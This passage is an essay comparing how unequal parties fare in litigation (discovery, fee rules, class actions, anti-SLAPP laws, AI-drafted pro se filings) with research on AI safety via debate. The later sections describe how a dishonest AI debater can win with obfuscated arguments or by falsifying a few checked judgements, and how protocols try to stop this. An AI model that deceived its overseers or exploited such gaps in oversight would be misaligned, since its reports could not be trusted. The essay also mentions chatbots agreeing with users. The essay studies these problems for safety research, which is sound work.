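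Surveys of large companies show much heavier burdens, mostly from the other side. Lawyers for Civil Justice and other business groups surveyed some of the largest American companies for a 2010 conference on civil litigation. In major cases that went to trial in 2008, the companies reported producing an average of almost five million pages, of which fewer than 5,000 became exhibits. But only a minority of the companies replied, the groups were campaigning for limits on discovery, and major trials are a tiny share of all cases. Pages that never became exhibits may also have been useful, for instance by leading a lawyer to the right witness.

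Newer data are scarce. Duke Law-Bolch Judicial Institute's *National Case-Based Survey of Counsel Regarding Discovery, Electronic Discovery, Litigation Practices* (2019) was meant to repeat the 2009 survey with cases that ended in late 2018, but only 91 lawyers replied, too few to support any conclusion. The best figures therefore come from before the 2015 limit on disproportionate discovery and before messaging apps multiplied the records companies keep. The limit probably lowered costs and the extra records probably raised them.

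### Unavoidable complexity and hidden motives

Many cases are expensive because the dispute is hard. In the metal press case, for example, both sides need an engineer. The lawyers in the 2009 survey rated the factual complexity of their cases from one to seven. In the later analysis, each extra point was associated with costs about 11 percent higher for plaintiffs and 13 percent higher for defendants. With the same amount at stake, the most complex cases would cost about twice as much as the simplest.

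Lee and Willging found that more contentious cases cost defendants more, by about 8 percent for each point on a seven-point scale, but found no such effect for plaintiffs. If attrition were a routine tactic against plaintiffs, we might expect their costs to rise too. The finding is only weak evidence against routine attrition, because a lawyer working for a contingency fee may respond to a bitter fight by doing less.

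A heavy defence can also be a sensible response to the case itself. Rasmusen (1998) describes a woman who was shot by her husband, a policeman, and sued New York City for failing to test its officers for mental disorders. She called fifteen witnesses and the city called none. She won, and the judge remarked disapprovingly on the city's failure to call any. A defendant who knows of such cases has good reason to call witnesses even against a claim that seems absurd.

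Each of the four tactics also has an innocent explanation. A claimant may ask for every document about the press because she cannot know which ones matter, and the manufacturer may send her 500,000 pages because that is what she asked for. Suppose a motion costs each side $9,000 and has a 10 percent chance of ending a claim on which the defendant expects to pay $140,000. The motion saves the defendant $14,000 on average, so it is worth filing even if the defendant does not care what it costs the claimant. A judge cannot tell whether the defendant filed it to save the $14,000 or to make the claimant spend $9,000.

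The best test would be whether the defendant would have done the same thing if it had cost the claimant nothing. Judges can rarely apply this test because the evidence is usually in legally protected communications between lawyers and clients. They may do better by looking at a party's conduct over a whole case or many cases, since a series of demands can be unreasonable even if each has a plausible purpose. But a judge handling a single lawsuit usually sees the demands one at a time.

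## What helps weaker parties, and how well does it work?

A judge who limits one excessive demand does little about the advantages a repeat player brings to every case. Galanter set out four broader ways to help weaker parties: change the rules, expand the courts, provide more legal services, or organise one-shotters into groups that can act as repeat players. He expected new rules to achieve the least on their own.

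### Why new rules are not enough

Courts attract people who cannot win in politics, because both sides are formally equal in court and a company's lobbyists are of little use. But somebody has to bring the test case, and a one-shotter will normally prefer a good settlement to doing so. Galanter noted a few exceptions. A prisoner challenging his conviction has plenty of time and nothing more to lose, and a doctor who will lose his licence if convicted gains from every year of delay.

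A party that wins a test case must then check for itself whether anyone follows the ruling, because the court has no staff to do so. An agency that loses can also write a slightly different policy with the same purpose. A lawyer for Mobilization for Youth, an antipoverty project in New York, thought this quite possible if a court struck down the welfare residency laws of the time. New rules can also have unexpected effects. After film censorship rules became more liberal, many censorship boards closed, but cinemas then faced a rougher fight with coalitions of local officials and private groups.

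Galanter thought weaker parties often already had good rules but lacked the means to use them. He cited housing officials who told rent strikers that their demands required new legislation, even though the officials already had the power to act. He most wanted to change the rules that affect the parties' strength in litigation, such as those on whether people can sue as a group or recover their lawyers' fees.

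Expanding the courts would reduce delay, so claimants could hold out for better settlements, though some of those claimants would be repeat players. Courts that investigate for themselves would do more to offset differences in the quality of lawyers. In its early years, California's Industrial Accident Commission told injured workers about their rights, filed their applications, checked their medical records and presented their cases, at almost no cost to them. Galanter observed that such American agencies tended to become more passive over time, and he expected lawyers to oppose them.

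### Paying for a single claim

Contingency fees let people sue without money upfront, and the resulting cases can change the law even without an organised campaign. Galanter cited a study by Friedman and Ladinsky of the "fellow servant" rule, which had stopped workers from suing their employer over a co-worker's carelessness. Injured workers had no other remedy and could sue at no initial cost, so they kept bringing cases, which gradually weakened the rule.

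The fee also gives the lawyer interests that differ from the client's. Jerome Carlin, whom Galanter quoted, found that many lawyers in fields such as personal injury depended on a go-between who sent them clients, and cared more about pleasing the go-between than the client, who was unlikely to return. Galanter expected these lawyers to support client-friendly reforms only if claims remained uncertain enough to need a lawyer.

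If the lawyer cannot afford to fund a case, an outside investor may pay for it in return for part of the award, usually getting nothing if the claim fails. This could help in a case like the tobacco lawsuit that Budd Larner tried to leave. Like an insurer, the investor can spread its risk by funding many claims, which makes it a repeat player too.

A funder and a claimant can easily disagree about whether to settle. Suppose a claimant has a 70 percent chance of winning $200,000, and her funder has already paid the $60,000 cost of the trial. Their contract gives the funder the first $120,000 of whatever she recovers. Just before the verdict, the defendant offers $130,000. If she accepts, the funder gets $120,000 and she gets $10,000. If she refuses, the funder gets $84,000 on average and she gets $56,000. The funder therefore wants to settle, although together they would get more on average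 by waiting for the verdict. A contract that gave the funder a fixed percentage of the recovery would bring their interests closer.

Fee shifting (the English rule is one form) helps a weaker claimant most when it applies only if she wins, as in some American civil rights cases. Suppose a claim is worth $50,000 and each side must spend $60,000 to litigate it. The table shows the claimant's average gain or loss if she pursues the claim.

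| Her chance of winning | Each side pays its own costs | Loser pays both sides' costs | Defendant pays her costs if she wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Loses $25,000 | Loses $1,000 | Gains $17,000 |
| 30% | Loses $45,000 | Loses $69,000 | Loses $27,000 |

Only the last rule makes the strong claim worth bringing. The weak claim still loses money under that rule, but weak claims become less costly to pursue, so a claimant who hopes for a quick settlement has more reason to try one. The defendant now risks $110,000 instead of $50,000, apart from its own costs, so it may fight harder. The claimant must still find $60,000 or a lawyer willing to wait for payment, and the judge may decide that some of the claimant's spending was unreasonable.

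### Joining claims together

Many claims are too small for any of these arrangements. Suppose a company overcharges 1,000 customers by $200 each, and proving it would cost $60,000. No customer would sue alone, but their claims total $200,000, so suing together is worthwhile if the chance of winning is above 30 percent. A class action lets one or a few of them sue on behalf of everyone.

Galanter pointed out that a class action also weakens the defendant's position. A company can accept some losses across a thousand separate claims, but it may not survive losing a single huge one. He quoted an opponent of class actions who imagined a company with $1 billion in assets facing a $2 billion claim. If the claim had a 10 percent chance of success, the expected loss would be $200 million, but the company might pay considerably more to avoid the risk of ruin. The class action would then have turned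 the company into something like a one-shotter and pushed it to settle for more than the merits justify.

People can also organise beyond a single lawsuit. Tenants can form a union, and songwriters can let an association such as ASCAP collect their royalties. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, chose its clients to advance a long campaign against racial restrictions on the sale of homes. This gave it the advantages of a repeat player over the opposing neighbourhood associations. Galanter thought even a simple way for customers to share complaints could help, because a company would then have to consider its reputation.

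Some one-shotters are hard to organise, however. In a very large group, each member may gain too little to justify the effort. Shoplifters have a common interest in lenient treatment but can hardly campaign for it openly. Careless drivers and accident victims are not stable groups, since the same person may be one this year and the other next.

Organised groups also need leaders, who become repeat players. Galanter noted that individual workers could be weak against their own union in arbitration. A similar conflict can arise in American multidistrict litigation, in which one federal judge handles the pretrial stages of similar lawsuits from around the country. The judge usually appoints a few of the plaintiffs' lawyers to lead the work for all the plaintiffs, including thousands who are not their clients. These lawyers can earn extra fees for this work, and leading one litigation helps qualify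 them to lead another.

Experience makes these lawyers harder for a large company to beat. But, like other lawyers for one-shotters, they will probably face the same opponents again, and they also want future judges to appoint them. They may therefore prefer to settle the whole litigation and collect their fees promptly, even if a longer fight would bring their clients more. Comparing the settlements that frequent leaders and newcomers reached in similar cases would help show which effect is larger, although the comparison could mislead if judges give the frequent leaders the hardest cases.

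### A right to counsel

A right to counsel provides a lawyer at public expense, so it helps people whose cases lawyers would not take for a contingency fee, such as tenants facing eviction. The experiments with tenants suggest that it can greatly reduce judgments against people who would otherwise have almost no help, but may achieve much less where court officials already help tenants.

Those experiments mostly measured what a lawyer does for one client, but a legal aid office with many clients can also act as a repeat player. The Mobilization for Youth lawyer explained that the welfare department could settle one case to avoid a precedent and change nothing else, but if it had to settle a thousand, its practice would have changed even if the law had not.

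Publicly funded lawyers bring new problems of delay and dependence on politicians. If thousands more tenants contest their evictions and the court hires no more judges, everyone waits longer. The government that pays for the lawyers may also dislike their success. When Ronald Reagan, as governor of California, vetoed funds for California Rural Legal Assistance, an official defended the veto by complaining that the programme had as much economic leverage as a large corporation. Galanter took the strength of opposition to such programmes and to class actions as a sign of which reforms the stronger parties thought would hurt them.

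### Suits brought to silence critics

Weaker parties also need protection when they are defendants. A SLAPP, or strategic lawsuit against public participation, is a suit meant to deter someone from speaking on a public issue by making it expensive and distressing to defend. George Pring and Penelope Canan coined the term in the 1980s, according to European Law Blog's *Abusing the Courts to Silence the Public*. The Maltese journalist Daphne Caruana Galizia, who investigated corruption, faced more than 40 civil and criminal defamation suits by the time she was murdered in 2017. A European campaign coalition has counted 1,303 SLAPPs between 2010 and 2024, though the count probably leaves out critics who gave in after a lawyer's letter.

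Suppose a company sues a journalist over an accurate article, and fighting the case to the end would cost each side €60,000. The company expects to lose, but she may withdraw the article to save €60,000. Now suppose a judge can dismiss the claim after each side has spent €5,000 and order the company to pay her costs. She then has little reason to withdraw the article, and the company would pay both sides' costs, €10,000 in total, and gain nothing. The Institute for Free Speech, an American advocacy group, says the prospect of a fee award also makes lawyers more willing to defend people with little money.

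This remedy depends on the judge recognising a bad claim early. It would have done little for Steel and Morris, because McDonald's partly won its case. A judge who dismisses claims too readily could also stop someone with a genuine complaint against a powerful newspaper before she can obtain evidence. In *Who benefits from Texas anti-SLAPP law*, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which supports such laws, found that individuals relied on the Texas law more than any other group. That is encouraging, but it does not show that the people suing them were more powerful or that their claims were bad.

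The European Union adopted Directive 2024/1069 in April 2024 to protect people from strategic lawsuits against public participation (SLAPPs). eucrim's *Anti-SLAPP Directive Published* explains that it covers manifestly unfounded claims and abusive proceedings in civil and commercial cases with cross-border implications. European Law Blog argues that even the test for abuse depends partly on how weak the claim is. National courts judge the claim's weakness under their own law, so protection may vary from country to country.

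Member states had until 7 May 2026 to put the directive into national law, and most missed the deadline. *Status of the Anti-SLAPP Directive Transpositions at the 7 May 2026 Deadline* (van Houtert and Pasqua, 2026) lists final laws in only seven of the 26 states the directive binds. Hungary did not appear to have started. According to EAPIL's *Commission Opens Infringement Proceedings Over Anti-SLAPP Directive Transposition* (2026), the European Commission opened proceedings on 15 July against 14 states, including Germany, Italy and Spain, for failing to report complete measures. The states had two months to reply, after which the Commission could issue a formal opinion, the last step before it can take a state to court.

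The content of the laws also varies. The Dutch draft made only one change to the country's code of civil procedure, allowing a court to require security for costs. Fakti's *What do the new rules against slap lawsuits provide* describes a broader law that Bulgaria's parliament has since adopted. The law covers purely domestic cases and some already under way, and judges are to consider unequal power between the parties as one sign of abuse. Scottish Legal News' *Aberdeen academic addresses European Parliament on anti-SLAPP protections* reports that Justin Borg-Barthet, a law professor, told committees of the European Parliament in November that several states had done only the minimum.

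Austria's bill, which was still a draft on 30 November 2026, also covers domestic cases, but the government had reduced the maximum penalty for an abusive claimant from 100 times the value of the claim to three times. A company that claimed €20,000 would risk a penalty of at most €60,000, instead of €2 million. In an open letter that Komarova (2026) published in *Austria*, seven media freedom organisations warned that a rich claimant could easily afford the lower penalty. They asked for one that takes account of the claimant's wealth and any earlier abusive suits. Given how much McDonald's was willing to spend on its libel case, they are probably right that the lower limit would not deter everyone.

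### Do language models help people without lawyers?

A chatbot can explain a procedure or draft a complaint for almost nothing, so it could make going to court cheaper without any legal reform. People without lawyers are filing more cases in American federal courts. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examined more than 4.5 million civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. Cases with at least one self-represented party made up about 11 percent of the total between 2005 and 2022 and 16.8 percent in 2025. Their number rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports 29,323 such cases in 2026 by May.

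Almost all of the increase came from plaintiffs. It was concentrated in types of case where many people already represented themselves, such as civil rights and foreclosure. The share barely changed in more complex types, such as product liability, which includes the injured worker's claim. A chatbot can help her write a complaint, but she would still need an engineer to examine the press.

Shah and Levy also ran AI-detection software on 1,600 complaints and found AI-written text in almost none from before 2023 and in 18 percent of those from early 2026. They think the surge is hard to explain without AI but do not claim to have proved that AI caused it. *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, from Georgetown Law, stresses that causation is unproven. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts suggests that growing consumer debt could also have brought more people to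 court. He told Law360 Pulse, for *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, that filings by people without lawyers also rose during the Great Recession, by nearly 13 percent between 2007 and 2013. The recent increase is much larger and faster, so a weak economy is unlikely to explain all of it.

A second study suggests that visible AI drafting does not explain all of the rise in self-represented filings either. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson 2026) found that self-represented plaintiffs filed an average of 6,423 cases a quarter after ChatGPT's release, up from 4,152 before. The increase amounts to about a third of the later cases. But in the two categories where the study examined the text, the share of freely written complaints that looked AI-drafted rose by only 14 percentage points. Many people may have used a chatbot for advice, or rewritten its draft, without leaving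 a trace the test could detect.

There is little sign that AI tools help people win. According to Law360 Pulse's report on Shah and Levy's data, judges dismissed about 60 percent of self-represented cases before AI and 63 percent afterwards. The share that settled rose from about 20 to 23 percent, and self-represented people still won fewer than 1 percent of cases. In Cohen-Sasson's data, complaints that looked AI-drafted contained more legal citations than other recent complaints, but judges dismissed 61.1 percent of them, compared with 53.6 percent of the others. Only 47 of the AI-flagged cases ended in a clear judgment for either side, too few to tell whether win rates differed.

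These figures do not show that a chatbot harms a given case, because the AI-drafted cases may have been weaker from the start. Cohen-Sasson suggests that the effort of writing a complaint used to discourage people with weak claims, and that chatbots tend to agree with their users where a lawyer might have warned them. Litigants as a group can also gain while success rates stay stable. If the settlement rates applied to every case filed, the number of settlements would have roughly doubled, from about 4,600 a year to 9,500. Nobody knows how much those settlements were worth or how many of the claims deserved one.

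Individual cases give mixed evidence on whether AI helps weaker parties. Nan Zhong contacted about 80 lawyers and legal organisations before using AI to help him sue four universities for racial discrimination. He has since partly defeated a motion to dismiss one of the suits. A woman without a lawyer filed five or six very long amended complaints in another case, and the court struck out most of them and then dismissed her case. The defendant's lawyer suspected that AI had helped to write the complaints, and thought she would have recovered something if she had had a lawyer.

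### Errors and unequal gains

The best-known errors are citations of court decisions that do not exist. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for relying on cases that ChatGPT had invented. A leading law firm has also admitted that AI "hallucinations" caused errors in a court filing, according to a news report cited in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026). Judges also object to long filings. When Judge Patrick Schiltz of Minnesota dismissed a suit by a self-represented litigant, he said that a litigant could not dump hundreds of pages on a court and expect it to sift through them.

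A one-shotter can lose her only case through an error, while a repeat player can learn from other people's errors. The same reference list includes a May 2026 guide called "Employer Playbook for Attacking AI Use in Pro Se Litigation", which collects recent sanctions against plaintiffs who used ChatGPT. An employer's lawyers can use it in every later case.

People who often sue without a lawyer do not seem to be the main users of AI. Cohen-Sasson found that 79.4 percent of the AI-flagged complaints came from people who had not appeared in the sample before, compared with 70.2 percent of the others. The new plaintiffs were not mainly the very poor either, since the share of self-represented plaintiffs whom courts excused from paying the filing fee in advance fell from 42.3 to 35.9 percent.

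The gains to large companies and their law firms are harder to measure, because they could already afford to sue and their use of AI may not lead to more cases. Shah and Levy's model suggests that they gain less from help with drafting, since their lawyers already wrote adequate documents. But they also have archives of earlier briefs for the software to draw on, and lawyers who can check what it writes. In the contest model, if a tool halves the cost of legal work for both sides, each spends as much as before and does twice as much work, so their chances of winning don't change. A tool that reduced only the weaker side's costs would raise that side's chance of winning.

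Self-represented cases already create more work for courts. By mid-2025, the average case produced 23.3 docket entries (filings, orders and other recorded events) in its first 180 days, up from 16.9 before AI. There were also more cases, so the total number of entries per court was 158 percent higher. The number of judges has not grown nearly as fast. If the extra work leads to longer delays, the claimants least able to wait will be hurt most, including those whom AI tools helped to file.

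## Does AI debate need equally powerful debaters?

A court has to accept whatever inequality exists between the two sides, but the designer of an AI debate can choose the debaters. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed two debaters of about the same strength, because this is the simplest way to stop a stronger side from winning a case it should lose. Later work has found that the dishonest debater can still have a much easier job, and has looked for rules that remove this advantage.

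### The game and the judge

Developers often train AI systems by having people rate their answers, but this stops working once the answers are too hard for people to rate. In AI debate, two systems each answer the same question. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true, useful information. One debater's win is the other's loss, and training makes both better at winning. If honesty is the best way to win, a developer can then use the trained system's answers without holding a debate each time.

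Irving and colleagues give the example of a judge who asks where to go on holiday. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. The judge leans towards Bali until the first debater points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate follows a single line of argument and leaves out the beaches and the weather, because each debater picks the point that most damages its opponent's case.

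A debate can therefore be much shorter than the full argument for the answer. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below a million. One debater says 78,498, of which 41,538 are in the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, so the other debater picks that half and asks the first to split it again. After about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge can check whether it is prime. The judge never has to count the primes, but the second debater has to know in every round which half contains the error.

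Irving and colleagues proved that if two debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, a judge with limited computing power can settle any problem in a class called PSPACE. A computer can solve these problems with a modest amount of memory, though it may need an astronomical amount of time.

Real systems have limits, so the method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as something to test in each setting, but they found it plausible after playing an informal game in which two people argued over whether a photograph, hidden from the judge, showed a cat or a dog. If the honest player points to the cat's green eye, the liar might call it a blade of grass. But then there should be more green above or below it, so the liar must invent something else. This resembles the argument that false testimony is harder to produce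 than true testimony because it has to fit the other evidence.

The game also differs from a lawsuit in two ways that should help the honest side. Both debaters may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a false one. An honest debater also needs to refute only one of its opponent's points, while a litigant who leaves a point unanswered may lose on it.

### Keeping the debaters equal

Irving and colleagues warn that a debater that is too strong may be able to lie in ways its opponent cannot refute. Their solution is self-play, in which one model plays both sides. The two debaters share weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so whatever one learns, the other learns too. Irving and colleagues also suggest letting each debater see the other's internal calculations from earlier turns. A debater could then easily discover its opponent's deliberate lie, though it might still find the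 lie hard to refute.

In the contest model, self-play is the case where effort costs both sides the same, so the odds depend only on the merits. The only computer experiment Irving and colleagues ran was of this kind. An image classifier had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. It was right 59.4 percent of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9 percent when an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing them. Both debaters searched for good pixels in the same way and for equally long, so the result does not show what happens when one can search further.

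Even identical debaters are unequal in some ways. Speaking second may be an advantage. A developer could measure it and correct for it by holding each debate twice, with the order reversed the second time. Training can also cycle between honesty and lying. Once both debaters have learned to be honest, they get out of practice at exposing lies, so one can go back to lying and win for a while.

Even two perfect debaters may fail to bring out the truth if the debate is too short. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied a simple model in which each argument reveals one true fact and a rational judge can take in only a limited number. For example, the question might be whether an odd number of three switches are on, when the judge thinks each switch is equally likely to be on or off. If each debater has two turns, the honest one can reveal only two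 of the switches. Its opponent can stall by revealing irrelevant facts, and the judge then has a 50 percent chance of being right. With three turns, the honest debater can reveal all three switches even if its opponent stalls. Kovařík and Carey proved that, in their model, the truth comes out if the answer depends on no more facts than each debater has turns.

### Flaws that neither side can find

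*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on debates between people about physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, even though both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

The standard illustration is factoring. A computer can quickly establish that a large number is composite, meaning that it is the product of smaller whole numbers, without finding those numbers. If the number is the product of two large primes, nobody knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to find them. Much of today's encryption depends on this difficulty.

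Suppose the dishonest debater claims that such a number is prime. It splits the range of possible factors in half and says that neither half contains one. Both debaters have run the quick test, so both know that one of these claims is false. The honest debater has to say which one, but it doesn't know. Whichever half it picks, the dishonest debater splits that half again and makes the same claim about each new half.

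RSA-2048, the number Barnes and Christiano use, is 2,048 binary digits long. Its smaller factor has at most 1,024 binary digits, so it takes about 1,024 halvings to narrow the range of candidates to one. In each round the dishonest debater has to name a midpoint, which is trivial arithmetic. An honest debater who guesses has a one in two chance of picking the right half, so its chance of still being on the right track is one in 1,024 after ten rounds and about one in a million after twenty. To choose correctly every time, it would have to be able to factor the number. So if the same model plays both sides with the same computing power, the side with the false answer wins.

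Both debaters can examine the same evidence here, the number itself, yet the one who is right has far more work to do.

The honest debater can still point out that the quick test proves one of the two statements false. But the dishonest debater can reply that the proof behind the test must contain an error, although it can't say where. The judge then sees two long arguments, each with an opponent who insists that some step is wrong. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, but so is almost every step in the dishonest one. Seeing the dishonest debater's internal calculations would not help the judge find the flaw, because that debater doesn't know where it is either.

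Barnes and Christiano do not think this particular example would defeat debate. A judge could learn that finding an error in a short proof is much easier than factoring, so a failure to find one is stronger evidence that none exists. In the physics debates, the judge had no such clue. The honest arguments were also long, with many steps where an error could have ruined them, and the judge often needed to be at least 99 percent sure of a single step to favour the honest side.

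They also describe a general recipe for the dishonest debater. The debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if its answer is right, and about 50 percent likely to be true if its answer is wrong. It assumes the claim is true and repeats the process. Before long it has either arrived at something true or collected enough false assumptions to defend almost anything.

A judge could accept any argument in which nobody finds a flaw, but then obfuscated arguments win. If the judge instead rejects every argument that might contain a hidden flaw, long honest arguments lose too. As with the burden of proof in court, the rule determines who benefits from doubt. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people should trust an argument only if a random search would expose its flaws, either because the argument is short or because its conclusion would be wrong only if it contained many errors.

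### Writing out the whole argument

One reply, from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), is to require one debater to write out its whole argument in steps that a person could check. The other debater names a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

This defeats the factoring trick. To show that a number has no factors, the dishonest debater would have to write out a check of every possible factor, which is impossible for a number the size of RSA-2048, while the honest debater only has to write out the steps of the quick test.

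An honest debater can find any error by reading the steps in order, so its work depends on the length of the argument and not on its opponent's ability. For an argument of T steps, it needs time roughly proportional to T log T, or about 20 million operations for a million steps, even if the opponent has unlimited computing power. The rules fix the length in advance, so a powerful opponent cannot win by producing more than the honest debater can read, as a company might in litigation by handing over 500,000 pages of documents. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is. The debaters therefore do not need equal power here, provided the honest one can get through the whole argument.

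The method needs more human judgments when people disagree. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a debater that reviews studies on caffeine and learning and has to leave out those with clear flaws. The debater might predict that 75 percent of people would see a flaw in a certain study. If its opponent objects, the judge asks many people whether they see one and compares the result with the prediction.

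The number of people needed grows with K², where K measures how far small changes in human judgement can shift the final answer. The method saves work only if K is well below the square root of the number of steps, which is 100 for an argument of 10,000 steps. A constant number of judgements can still be large. With the constants in the published protocol, a single disputed step would need about 20 million human judgements even at K = 1, because the judge must detect an error of one part in 600 in the predicted probability. A tighter analysis would probably lower that number.

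The theorems cover only answers that can be supported by a written argument of manageable length. An AI system might recognise the right answer from patterns in its training data even when an argument that a person could check would be far too long to write. The theorems also assume that the debaters can accurately predict human judgements and that those judgements are sound. When the task is to find a solution, such as a research plan, the theorems account for the work of defending the solution but not the work of finding it.

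### Making the prover bear the doubt

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, try to keep debates short without letting hidden flaws win. They give the two debaters different jobs:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover breaks its argument into a small number of claims, q.
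3. The estimator gives probabilities for those claims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. The prover picks one claim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
5. They repeat the process on that claim for d rounds, until a person can judge what is left.

The prover earns an initial reward if its answer agrees with a random draw from the estimator's first probability. After that, it gains if it correctly predicts the direction of an error by the estimator. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. In the middle rounds, the estimator makes an error if its new probabilities don't fit its previous one, and in the last round, if it disagrees with the human judge.

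The estimator does not have to find the flaw. In the factoring example, it gives the number almost no chance of being prime and admits that it doesn't know where the factor is. Suppose neither the estimator nor the prover can do better than guess where the factor lies, and the prover bets that the estimator's probability for one interval is too low.

| Number of intervals | Estimated chance that the chosen one has no factor | Prover's gain if it has none | Prover's loss if it has the factor | Average gain |
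|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 4 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 |
| 8 | 7/8 | 1/8 | 7/8 | 0 |

The prover could gain an advantage only by knowing something about the factor's location that the estimator doesn't. The prover effectively carries the burden of proof, so a flaw that neither side can find no longer helps it.

The same rule can hurt an honest prover. Suppose its main claim is true only if four smaller claims are all true, and they are. A dishonest estimator can say that exactly one of the four is false and that it doesn't know which. It then gives each smaller claim a 75 percent chance of being true, which is only 25 points off, although it is completely wrong about the main claim. An honest estimator would give the same probabilities if one smaller claim really were false and nobody could tell which.

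Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the argument to be stable, meaning that small errors about the smaller claims cannot cause a large error about the main one. If the chance of an error about each smaller claim is at most ε, the chance of an error about the main claim must be at most ρε, where the number ρ (rho) measures the argument's stability. The table compares the argument above with one in which any two of the four claims would be enough. In both, all four claims are true and the estimator starts out completely wrong.

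| | All four claims needed | Any two claims enough |
|---|---|---|
| Stability number, ρ | 4 | 4/3 |
| Smallest error on each claim that hides the estimator's mistake | 25 points | 75 points |
| Smallest error left after five rounds | 0.1 points | 24 points |

The rewards also grow by a factor of ρ each round, so catching the estimator in a late round makes up for earlier losses. An honest prover with a stable argument can then expect to come out ahead against an estimator of any size, as long as the prover knows the answers to all its smaller claims.

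An honest estimator needs more computing power than the prover. The theorem's upper bound on the estimator's size is proportional to q·2^(3q), because the estimator has to assign a probability to every combination of true and false claims.

| Claims per round, q | q·2^(3q) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 128 |
| 3 | 1,536 |
| 4 | 16,384 |
| 8 | 134,217,728 |

These figures are not literal multiples of the prover's computing power, because the bound also grows with the length of the question, the square of the number of rounds and the square of the accuracy required, and it omits constants. The accuracy matters a great deal because the estimator's errors must be smaller than the honest prover's reward, which shrinks as ρ rises. With five rounds, the bound is about 530,000 times as large for the argument that needs all four claims as for the one that needs any two.

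These demands can conflict. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of the published studies support. The conclusion has a ρ of only 4, because a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn it. But if there were 300 studies and the prover listed each as a separate claim, q·2^(3q) would have 274 digits. The prover would have to sort the studies into small groups, some of which would be closely divided and so less stable.

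The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint. The earlier definition of stability used conditional probabilities (the chance that one claim is true given the others), whereas the corrected one uses the probability of each claim separately.

The corrected theorem still leaves three gaps. It does not protect a true answer if every argument the prover can find for it is unstable. It concerns average rewards over many questions, so the judge may be wrong about any particular question. It also shows that a good enough estimator exists but gives no practical way to build one. The procedure in the proof needs the true answers at every step, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge it "cannot be run". They suggest training the estimator several times for each time the prover trains, which gives up the equality that self-play was meant to provide.

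### Doing without the second debater

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two equally capable models, one of them truthful, which "may not be realistic". The objection about equal capability applies to the 2018 proposal but not to doubly-efficient debate, in which an honest debater can beat an opponent with unlimited computing power. The objection about truthfulness is harder to answer, because a second debater offers no protection unless it tries to expose the first one's errors.

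Chen and colleagues remove the second debater and have a single prover convince the judge. This works if the computation is robust, meaning its result stays the same even if a small share of the human judgements are wrong. If that share is 1 percent, a cheating prover must falsify more than 1 percent of the judgements to change the result, so checking 300 of them at random would catch the prover at least 95 percent of the time.

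The prover must not be able to change its list of judgements once it knows which ones the judge will check. In one version, it first commits to the full list with a cryptographic code that works like a sealed envelope, and proves that its result follows from the list. The judge then opens a few entries at random and compares them with what people actually say.

The prover has no opponent, but its computing power still matters because this version is secure only if the prover can't break the cryptography. Other versions are secure even against a prover with unlimited computing power, but they need more rounds and more work from the judge.

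Chen and colleagues also have a method for computations that are not robust. It queries the source of information only once, but that source must behave like a simple polynomial, a formula whose value at one random point can reveal an error elsewhere. A database can be converted into this form, but somebody must be able to calculate the formula at points that don't correspond to any entry. There is no obvious reason why human judgement would have this structure.

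Neither method covers every computation, and Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover method of this kind can. If the result depends on each of a million judgements, the judge has to check them all unless a second debater can point out a wrong one.

### One bad clause or many studies

The three replies differ most in how they treat an argument that a single error can ruin. The table compares a 1,000-clause contract, in which every clause must be sound, with a conclusion supported by two-thirds of 300 studies.

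| Method | What it demands | The contract | The studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate | An honest debater that can read the whole written argument | Works if people judge clauses consistently | Works even if people sometimes disagree |
| Prover-estimator debate | An honest estimator with more computing power than the prover | May reject a sound contract, or cost far more | Works if the prover can form small, stable groups |
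| Single prover | A robust computation or a structured source of information | No guarantee from spot checks | About 17 random checks catch a cheat 95 percent of the time |

Doubly-efficient debate handles the contract best, but only when human judgement is reliable. If people disagree slightly about every clause, the differences can add up across the contract. K may then be close to 1,000, and the judge would need more human judgements than reviewing every clause would take.

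Chen and colleagues use a long legal contract to explain why people need such methods, but the example is awkward for them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used it in 2023 and pointed out that misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions. Chen and colleagues suggest making a task robust by putting each question to several people and taking the majority answer. That protects against occasional human mistakes, but not against a prover that chooses where to cheat. If five people judged each of the 1,000 clauses, the prover could change the verdict on one clause by falsifying three of the 5,000 answers, and 300 random checks would find a falsified answer only about one time in six.

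## What happens in experiments when debaters or judges are unequal?

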